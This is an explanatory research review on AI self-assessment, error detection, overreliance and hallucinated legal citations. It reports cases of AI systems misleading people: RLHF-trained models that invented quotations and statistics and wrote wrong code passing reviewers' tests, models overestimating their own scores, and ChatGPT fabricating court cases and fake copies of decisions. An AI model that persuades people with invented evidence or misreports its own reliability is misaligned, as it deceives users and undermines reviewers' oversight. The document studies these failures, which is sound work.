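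More capable models aren't reliably better at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, with reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve the tasks first. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Forecasts improved with general ability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. *BAGEN* (2026) reports only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how often agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) succeed and how well they predict whether a task is feasible.

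More reasoning may not help much either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that it had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, but giving them better information about the task improved their estimates. Agents can also miss plain signs that a task is impossible. According to *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), they often continue when they lack a capability the task requires.

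### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A forecast can help decide which tasks to attempt, or whether to stop an attempt that is going badly. Models and the programs that monitor them are much better at choosing tasks than at deciding whether to stop, but the usual AUROC does not show this difference.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, it does no better than chance because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

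The same thing happens on a large scale in the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, where over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that watched the early steps had an AUROC of just 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping attempts early saved resources only once this same-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Using the forecasts to decide which tasks should get more computing worked better than using them to stop attempts early. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to forecast its own results and found much the same. The agent learned much more about which tasks it would fail than about which attempts at a task would fail.

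The ability to pick out hard tasks may not be self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, their forecasts added almost nothing to their overall accuracy as a guide to which would do better. A model's forecast therefore predicted another model's results about as well as its own, much as Xiao and colleagues found on MMLU. Such forecasts are still useful for choosing among conjectures, but less useful for deciding which of several models should get a task.

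### Whether forecasts improve during a task

Barkan and colleagues had ten models forecast whether they would succeed after every step of 499 software repairs. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models worked, as people's usually do, but only four models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models improved early on, as their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but they lost this gain as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

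Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a task, the average estimate of success dropped from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex. At first the drop brought estimates closer to the actual success rate, but they fell about as much on tasks the models would solve as on tasks they would fail. Stopping every attempt with a low estimate would therefore have ended many that were going to succeed.

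The two studies differ on the direction, perhaps because the working model rated itself in one and a separate copy rated the work in the other. Both found that seeing the work in progress adds little reliable information.

Research tasks show a clearer improvement, but only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, then rose to 0.85 at completion.

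Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for the ambassador, then the laureate, then both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led it to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. Its earlier confidence estimates were based on searches it had since abandoned. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction.

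This may also explain why finishing helps on research questions but not on software repairs. An agent that has found a person who fits every clue has good evidence that it is right, but a repair can look correct and still fail tests the agent hasn't seen. Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it.

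### Whether models learn from failure

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

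Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had raised its threshold for how likely success had to be before it accepted, but it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models still forecast success more than half the time on average, although they had failed on half of such tasks.

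The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, and even somewhat cautious, but the forecasts were too high and cost them money. This is encouraging in one respect, because lowering a model's forecasts is probably easier than teaching it to recognise which tasks it can do. However, the contracts were simpler than most real work. The tested models had either all solved or all failed each task, which probably made the good ones easier to pick out.

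### How people compare

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict their scores before a task and estimate them afterwards. The task was to identify 20 quick sketches in one study and to answer 22 trivia questions in another. The last two columns of the table below give the average distance between the estimated and actual scores.

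| | Actual score | Predicted before | Estimated after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (of 20)** | | | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
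| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

People's estimates of their scores on the sketches improved with experience, while the chatbots' got worse. Gemini identified about one of the 20 sketches and then estimated that it had got 14 right. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can learn about their own performance in a way that chatbots can't, perhaps because people notice how hard they are finding the task.

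The trivia results don't fit this explanation well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates improved on trivia while people's did not, and the model was underconfident both times. In both studies, ChatGPT predicted its score before the task at least as accurately as people predicted theirs.

These tasks were short, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for their long coding tasks, because collecting them would have cost far more. Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians also misjudge open problems, and sometimes spend years on ones they never solve. But without human forecasts for the same 87 conjectures, we can't say whether an expert would have predicted the outcomes better than the model.

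## Do errors become harder to notice as models improve?

A model that misjudges how likely it is to be right does less harm if people notice its mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a post about helping people review ChatGPT's code, says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle". This could mean that wrong answers look more like right ones, that models give wrong answers to questions they used to avoid, or that mistakes turn up on easy questions that nobody thinks to check.

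### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. People judged the output of 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

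The rewards were designed to approximate human judgement. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and another on users' votes on chatbot replies in general. For programming, programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Wrong answers accepted: before RLHF | after | All judgements that were mistaken: before | after |
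|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models were barely better at either task, but reviewers accepted their wrong answers much more often. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

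Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic figures, and a reviewer cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test reviewers wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

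The experiment shows that training models on human approval can make their errors harder to notice, but it doesn't show that this happens whenever models improve. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. The effect is therefore probably weaker where developers can check answers automatically, as in much of math and programming, than where they depend on a rater's opinion. The models were also small, and reviewers with more time might have done better.

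*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which a model can supply as easily for a false answer as for a true one. Some errors also leave no visible sign. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble detecting missing steps in an argument than detecting contradictions or fabrications.

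*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of improvement more directly, using models as the reviewers. Fifteen models solved problems in math, general knowledge and logic, then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. They caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. This fits OpenAI's warning well, but the reviewers were GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and people may notice different errors.

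### When the obvious errors disappear first

Errors can also become harder to notice on average without any single error becoming subtler. Suppose a reader notices 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and a newer model avoids nine tenths of the obvious errors an older model made but only a quarter of the subtle ones.

| In 1,000 answers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Noticed | Missed | Share noticed |
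|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Newer model | 8 | 15 | about 10 | about 13 | 44% |

The newer model's errors are much harder to notice on average, but the reader misses only about half as many as with the older model. A model can therefore be safer to use even though its mistakes have become more subtle. The benefit disappears if the reader trusts the newer model so much that they stop checking. They would then miss all 23 errors, almost as many as they missed with the older model.

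Training on human feedback mostly corrects the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain are likely to be harder to notice. Made-up citations, which are easy to expose, have nearly disappeared from the newest models.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* shows which errors may remain as models improve. The models got nearly all the questions right, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different developers gave the same wrong answers, so asking a second model would not have exposed the mistake.

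But selection can't fully explain why errors become harder to notice. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase in how often reviewers accepted wrong answers can't have come from a change in which questions the model failed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between how hard a problem was and how often reviewing models caught wrong answers to it, so problem difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why stronger models' errors were harder to catch. A stronger model might still avoid the crude mistakes on a given problem and make only the subtle ones, which would be another kind of selection.

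As models improve, their wrong answers probably become more persuasive, and the errors that are easy to catch probably disappear. If reviewers struggle more with each new model, a developer can't tell from this alone which change is responsible.

### Questions that models used to avoid

Models can also make their failures harder to notice by answering questions that earlier models would have avoided. The main evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. The researchers tested them on adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information, such as reordering a list, and worded each task in 15 ways.

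They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant response could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that didn't answer the question. Their measure of overreach is essentially the same as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience.

Later GPT models got more questions right but also gave more wrong answers, because avoidance fell faster than accuracy rose. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include matched pairs of models before and after post-training, which helps separate the effect of post-training from that of size. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Larger base models also gave more wrong answers and avoided fewer questions than smaller ones. Avoidance did not rise much on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

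Much of the early avoidance was text that failed to address the question, and post-trained models were more likely to avoid a question by saying that they didn't know, so this shouldn't be read as a loss of modesty. But detecting a plausible wrong answer takes some knowledge or effort, while a rambling non-answer is an obvious failure.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are anecdotal, and the models date from 2024. The AA-Omniscience figures suggest that guessing can fall as well as rise in newer models, since GPT-6 Astra guesses much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Models are instructed to abstain when unsure on that benchmark, so this is not a replication of the *Nature* study, but it does show that a highly capable model can leave some questions unanswered.

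### Mistakes on easy questions

People can limit the damage from errors if they know where to expect them. In the *Nature* study, questions that people expected to be harder were harder for the models, so human judgement was of some use. But Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the answers. A model that could add numbers of 50 digits or more might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the same sum was written with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

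Human reviewers often missed these errors. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and could say they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. In the other tasks, they did not reliably catch errors at any level of difficulty. They often accepted wrong answers to hard questions even though they could see the questions were hard. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that used tools or sophisticated reasoning.

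Researchers at Google have since tested much newer models on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group test the same skill with small changes. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without a calculator or other tools.

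A model might get such a question right once and wrong the next time, so the main score is the chance that it answers each of the four questions in a group correctly on all four tries. The last column below shows what this chance would be if all 16 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
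| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score. Refusals and answers cut off by a length limit lowered the two Claude models' scores by three to five points, but these failures are easy to notice. All five models did better than the last column because their errors clustered on particular questions. When GPT-6.2 Astra got a question wrong once, it had a more than 90% chance of also getting it wrong on three more tries. For the other 17 models tested, the chance was about 50% to 70%. Asking again would therefore expose some of the other models' errors but very few of Astra's. Methods that look for disagreement between answers, such as semantic entropy, would also miss most of Astra's errors.

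Trying a few similar questions may not reveal the weakness either. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question accounted for 78 of their wrong answers, and the other three for only 11 in total. Someone who tested a model on only those three would probably conclude that it could do the task.

Readers also had little warning that an answer was wrong. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their failures. About 40% of the failures were off by one or had a single wrong element, which a reader would have to redo the task to notice. Claude models expressed doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the doubt was a useful warning.

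People would probably also misjudge which answers to check. The human participants did worst on math, logic and language and best on questions about images, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A person who judges difficulty by their own experience might check a model's logic carefully and trust its counting, when the opposite would catch more errors. This is consistent with the *Nature* study, which compared easier and harder questions within each task. A longer sum can be harder for both people and models, even if models do better on sums than on pictures.

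These scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, less than the best models scored on the full set. Nobody measured how often people would get all 16 tries right.

### Why rare errors matter in long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

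$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A model would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance of completing all 100 steps without an error. If its errors cluster, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*, the same accuracy gives a higher chance of a faultless run.

Noticing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the error rate per step is *e* and a reviewer catches and fixes a share *k* of the errors, the chance that *n* steps all end up right is

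$$\bigl(1 - e(1-k)\bigr)^n$$

A more accurate model can produce a worse final result if its remaining errors are hard enough to spot. A model with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If a reviewer catches half its errors, the chance that none slip through rises to 61%, and if the reviewer catches 90% of them, it rises to 90%. A model with a 2% error rate would succeed 82% of the time if the reviewer caught 90% of its errors, so it would be a better choice than the 1% model if the reviewer could catch only half of that model's errors.

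### What models and tools can catch

Reviewers are also improving, because models can help them check for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which bugs a review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The inserted bugs may not resemble the ones models make, but on code with natural errors, people still preferred the model's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

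CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted those they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without the critic's comments, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison is not quite fair, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers and its comments may have swayed the reviewers. But it suggests that human reviewers miss some errors, which then enter the training data as examples of good answers.

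Later models are much better at checking solutions for errors. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians and 29 models grade the same 1,860 steps, taken from 200 solutions to competition problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Weak models marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the wrong steps, while GPT-5 caught at least 79%. GPT-5 also judged whole solutions with about 90% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong ones. Stronger models may make subtler errors, but they can also catch errors that earlier models missed.

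Having a model check its own work is less promising. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each one. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. For example, a model that accepted 30% of the others' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

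Adding models as reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading models together gave only about as much information as two independent reviewers. Some models are also easy to fool. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers about 81% of the time on average, compared with 6% for OpenAI's o1.

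Formal proof avoids these problems where it is available. A proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. Pandit and colleagues used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of work that is hard to verify. About a year later, in November 2026, Alpöge published a Lean formalisation of the hypothesis and its generalised form, which Kelly and colleagues cite as a sign of models' progress.

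Even with a proof checker, people have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. A missing condition can make the problem easier, as it did for two of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's conjectures. Proof checkers also can't settle most everyday questions, such as whether a symptom is serious or a contract term is unusual.

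## Do people know when to trust a model's answer?

OpenAI warned in GPT-4's system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. People try a model on subjects they know, find that it is usually right, and then trust it on subjects where they couldn't tell if it was wrong. This can lead to overreliance, where people trust a model more than its accuracy warrants and miss its mistakes. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and more widely used.

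People who test a model on facts they know will tend to overestimate its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, because models do best on facts that appear often in their training data, and those are also the facts most people know. There is still some reason to extend trust from one subject to another, since a model that is right about history is probably better than average at geography too.

### When less checking outweighs better accuracy

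Suppose a share *e* of a model's answers are wrong, and a person checks a share *k* of all answers, without knowing in advance which ones are wrong. If every check catches the error, the share of answers with an uncaught error is

$$u = e\,(1-k)$$

| | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Wrong and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Newer model, same checking | 5% | 80% | 1% |
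| Newer model, less checking | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

The newer model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but slightly more of them get through if the person nearly stops checking. Better accuracy still wins as long as

$$\frac{1-k_{\text{new}}}{1-k_{\text{old}}} \;<\; \frac{e_{\text{old}}}{e_{\text{new}}}$$

A more accurate model leaves fewer unchecked errors only if the share of answers people don't check grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Here the error rate fell by a factor of 4, but the unchecked share grew by a factor of 4.5, from 20% to 90%. There would have been fewer unchecked errors if people had checked more than 20% of the newer model's answers.

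Only people who checked more than 75% of the older model's answers can end up worse off in this way. Anyone who checked fewer would be better off with the newer model even if they stopped checking altogether. If the newer model's error rate were below 4%, even the person who used to check 80% could stop checking and let fewer errors through than before.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that checks are perfect. If checks catch only half of the errors in the answers people check, the share of all answers with uncaught errors is 12% for the older model and 4.75% for the newer one. The newer model is worse only if checks catch more than about 97% of the errors in checked answers. If they caught 90% of those errors for the older model and none for the newer one, the newer model would still be slightly better, with 5% uncaught errors against 5.6%.

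The outcome OpenAI warned about is therefore possible but far from inevitable, at least when measured by uncaught errors per answer. The total number of uncaught errors could rise more easily, because people use better models more. If the uncaught share fell from 4% to 2% but people asked three times as many questions, there would be 50% more uncaught errors.

It makes sense to check the newer model less when little is at stake, because only one check in twenty finds an error, compared with one in five for the older model. OpenAI did not report how often people actually check, so we can't tell whether they check too little.

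### How people judge a model's answers

People reading an answer have to judge its reliability from their own knowledge and the answer's wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' own probabilities, which the participants never saw.

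| AUROC | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities did much better, so the models had useful information that their explanations failed to convey. (The paper's formula for this measure gives no credit for ties. If the analysis followed it exactly, the human figures are somewhat too low, because people tend to repeat round numbers.)

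People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence roughly evenly. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of these correctly, whereas OpenAI reports 70% for it on MMLU as a whole. A participant who relied on the 70% figure would have looked overconfident by 15 points. But people's expected calibration error (ECE) in the GPT-3.5 experiments was about 0.29, so the choice of questions can explain only about half of that error.

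People who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right were no better calibrated about GPT-3.5's answers than other people. Their AUROC was slightly higher (0.600 against 0.579), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study had few experts, so it doesn't show that experts can't spot errors. The median participant expected to score between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic, when guessing would give 25%.

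### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw answers in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and gave no reasons.

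People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. Long explanations therefore made people more confident in answers, whether right or wrong.

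Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write explanations that sound more confident than the probabilities they assign to their answers. People who rate replies during RLHF tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to produce them whether or not the answer is correct. Or a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever best supports it, as GPT-4 did when it invented a factorisation to justify calling a prime number composite. The experiments don't test either possibility.

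### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People were much more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not sure. But in the experiment the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, because each question appeared with every style of wording.

To estimate the effect of wording that reflects a model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match that confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, people were better calibrated than with the models' normal explanations, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both improvements appeared for all three models.

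This is encouraging for Yona and colleagues' proposal that models should give doubtful answers but label them as doubtful. It is still a simulation, though, since nobody used a model whose wording was consistently honest. People might do better with such a model because they could learn to take its "not sure" seriously, but they might also stop noticing the phrase after seeing it many times. A trial in which people asked their own questions over several weeks would be a much better guide.

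Wording that matches a model's confidence is also only as informative as that confidence. The models in this study had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they would still have expressed confidence in many wrong answers. Newer models often give no warning at all, as their failures on *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people tell better which of its answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

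The likely reason is that these participants had no better alternative. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check the answer, ask an expert or postpone the decision. A warning in a chatbot should therefore help a doctor with a reference book more than a patient without one.

### How hedging can backfire

OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that the model tended to hedge, and that some of the company's early studies suggested this could itself encourage overreliance. A model that often hedges seems careful, so people may trust it more, even when it gives a wrong answer without hedging. The system card gives no details of these studies, so the size of the effect is unclear.

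A simple example shows how this could happen even if the hedges carry real information. Say a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A hedged answer is then wrong half the time, and an unhedged one only 12.5% of the time. Now compare three people whose checks always catch the error:

| | Answers checked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 80 answers at random | 80 | 4 |
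| Checks 50 answers at random | 50 | 10 |
| Checks only the hedged answers | 20 | 10 |

Someone who used to check half of the answers can now check only the hedged ones, doing less than half the work and missing no more errors. But someone who used to check 80 answers would miss 10 errors instead of 4 if they started treating the unhedged ones as safe. They would do better to check all the hedged answers and spend the remaining 60 checks on the others, which would leave an average of 2.5 errors.

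OpenAI also warned that people may pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time. This seems most likely when a model hedges on nearly everything, because the hedges then give users little help in telling which answers are wrong. OpenAI made GPT-4 firmer in refusing requests that broke its rules and more willing to help with safe ones, partly so users would not learn to disregard its refusals. It also asked developers building products on GPT-4 to explain the model's limitations, encourage users to evaluate its output critically, and avoid implying that it is human.

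### Invented cases in court

Some of the best-documented examples of people relying on made-up answers come from courts. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes a well-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers said they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. That limited access would also have made it hard for them to check ChatGPT's answers.

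When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, finding that they had acted in bad faith by defending the cases instead of correcting the record. Asking a chatbot to support its own claim is a very poor check, because it can make up the evidence as easily as the claim.

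Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had recorded 1,455 cases of AI hallucination in legal filings by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by late November. The cases come from dozens of countries, but coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate count for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

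The database mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, it leaves out allegations made only by the other side, and it can't include inventions that no one noticed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to check a citation. But more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, who could have checked their citations.

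### Why case counts don't measure error rates

The number of recorded cases depends on much more than how often models make things up. Roughly,

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times a \times h \times m \times d$$

where *N* is the number of court filings, *a* is the share that people write with AI, *h* is the share of those drafts that contain an invention, *m* is the share of these that people file without noticing it, and *d* is the share of the resulting filings that a court identifies and the database picks up. If the use of AI doubles and detection also doubles, the count will double even if drafts are only half as likely to contain an invention. A rising total is therefore compatible with models that are getting more accurate.

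The number of new cases per quarter has been falling. It is more informative than the total, which can only go up unless entries are removed. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

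Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, courts had decided about 1,630 of the cases by 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 at the time. About a tenth of the cases would then have been added later. The most recent quarters, particularly the fourth, may be incomplete for the same reason.

Even so, there has probably been a real improvement. Lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts now know to look for fake cases, so they are probably no worse at detecting them. If use is rising and detection is no worse, either models are inventing fewer cases or people are catching more of them before filing. Fewer inventions would fit the Stanford finding that fabricated citations have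 nearly disappeared in the newest models, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from the counts.

The rate of invented citations in court filings is hard to measure directly. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 that found no spike in invalid case citations. One reason Sobel, Liu and Park give is that humans make citation errors too. Ordinary typing errors can also produce a reference to a case that doesn't exist, and may be common enough to hide the invented ones. All 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database would make up only about 0.1% of two million filings. The study suggests that invented citations were not common enough by 2025 to stand out, but they may still have been common in filings written with AI.

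### Errors that a quick check misses

Checking whether a case exists is easy. Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that looks up a case by its citation, and a version for developers that checks all the citations in a document against more than 18 million known ones. But a real case may not support the point the lawyer cites it for, and finding that out requires reading the case. The case may also have been overturned, and checking for that requires a different kind of database.

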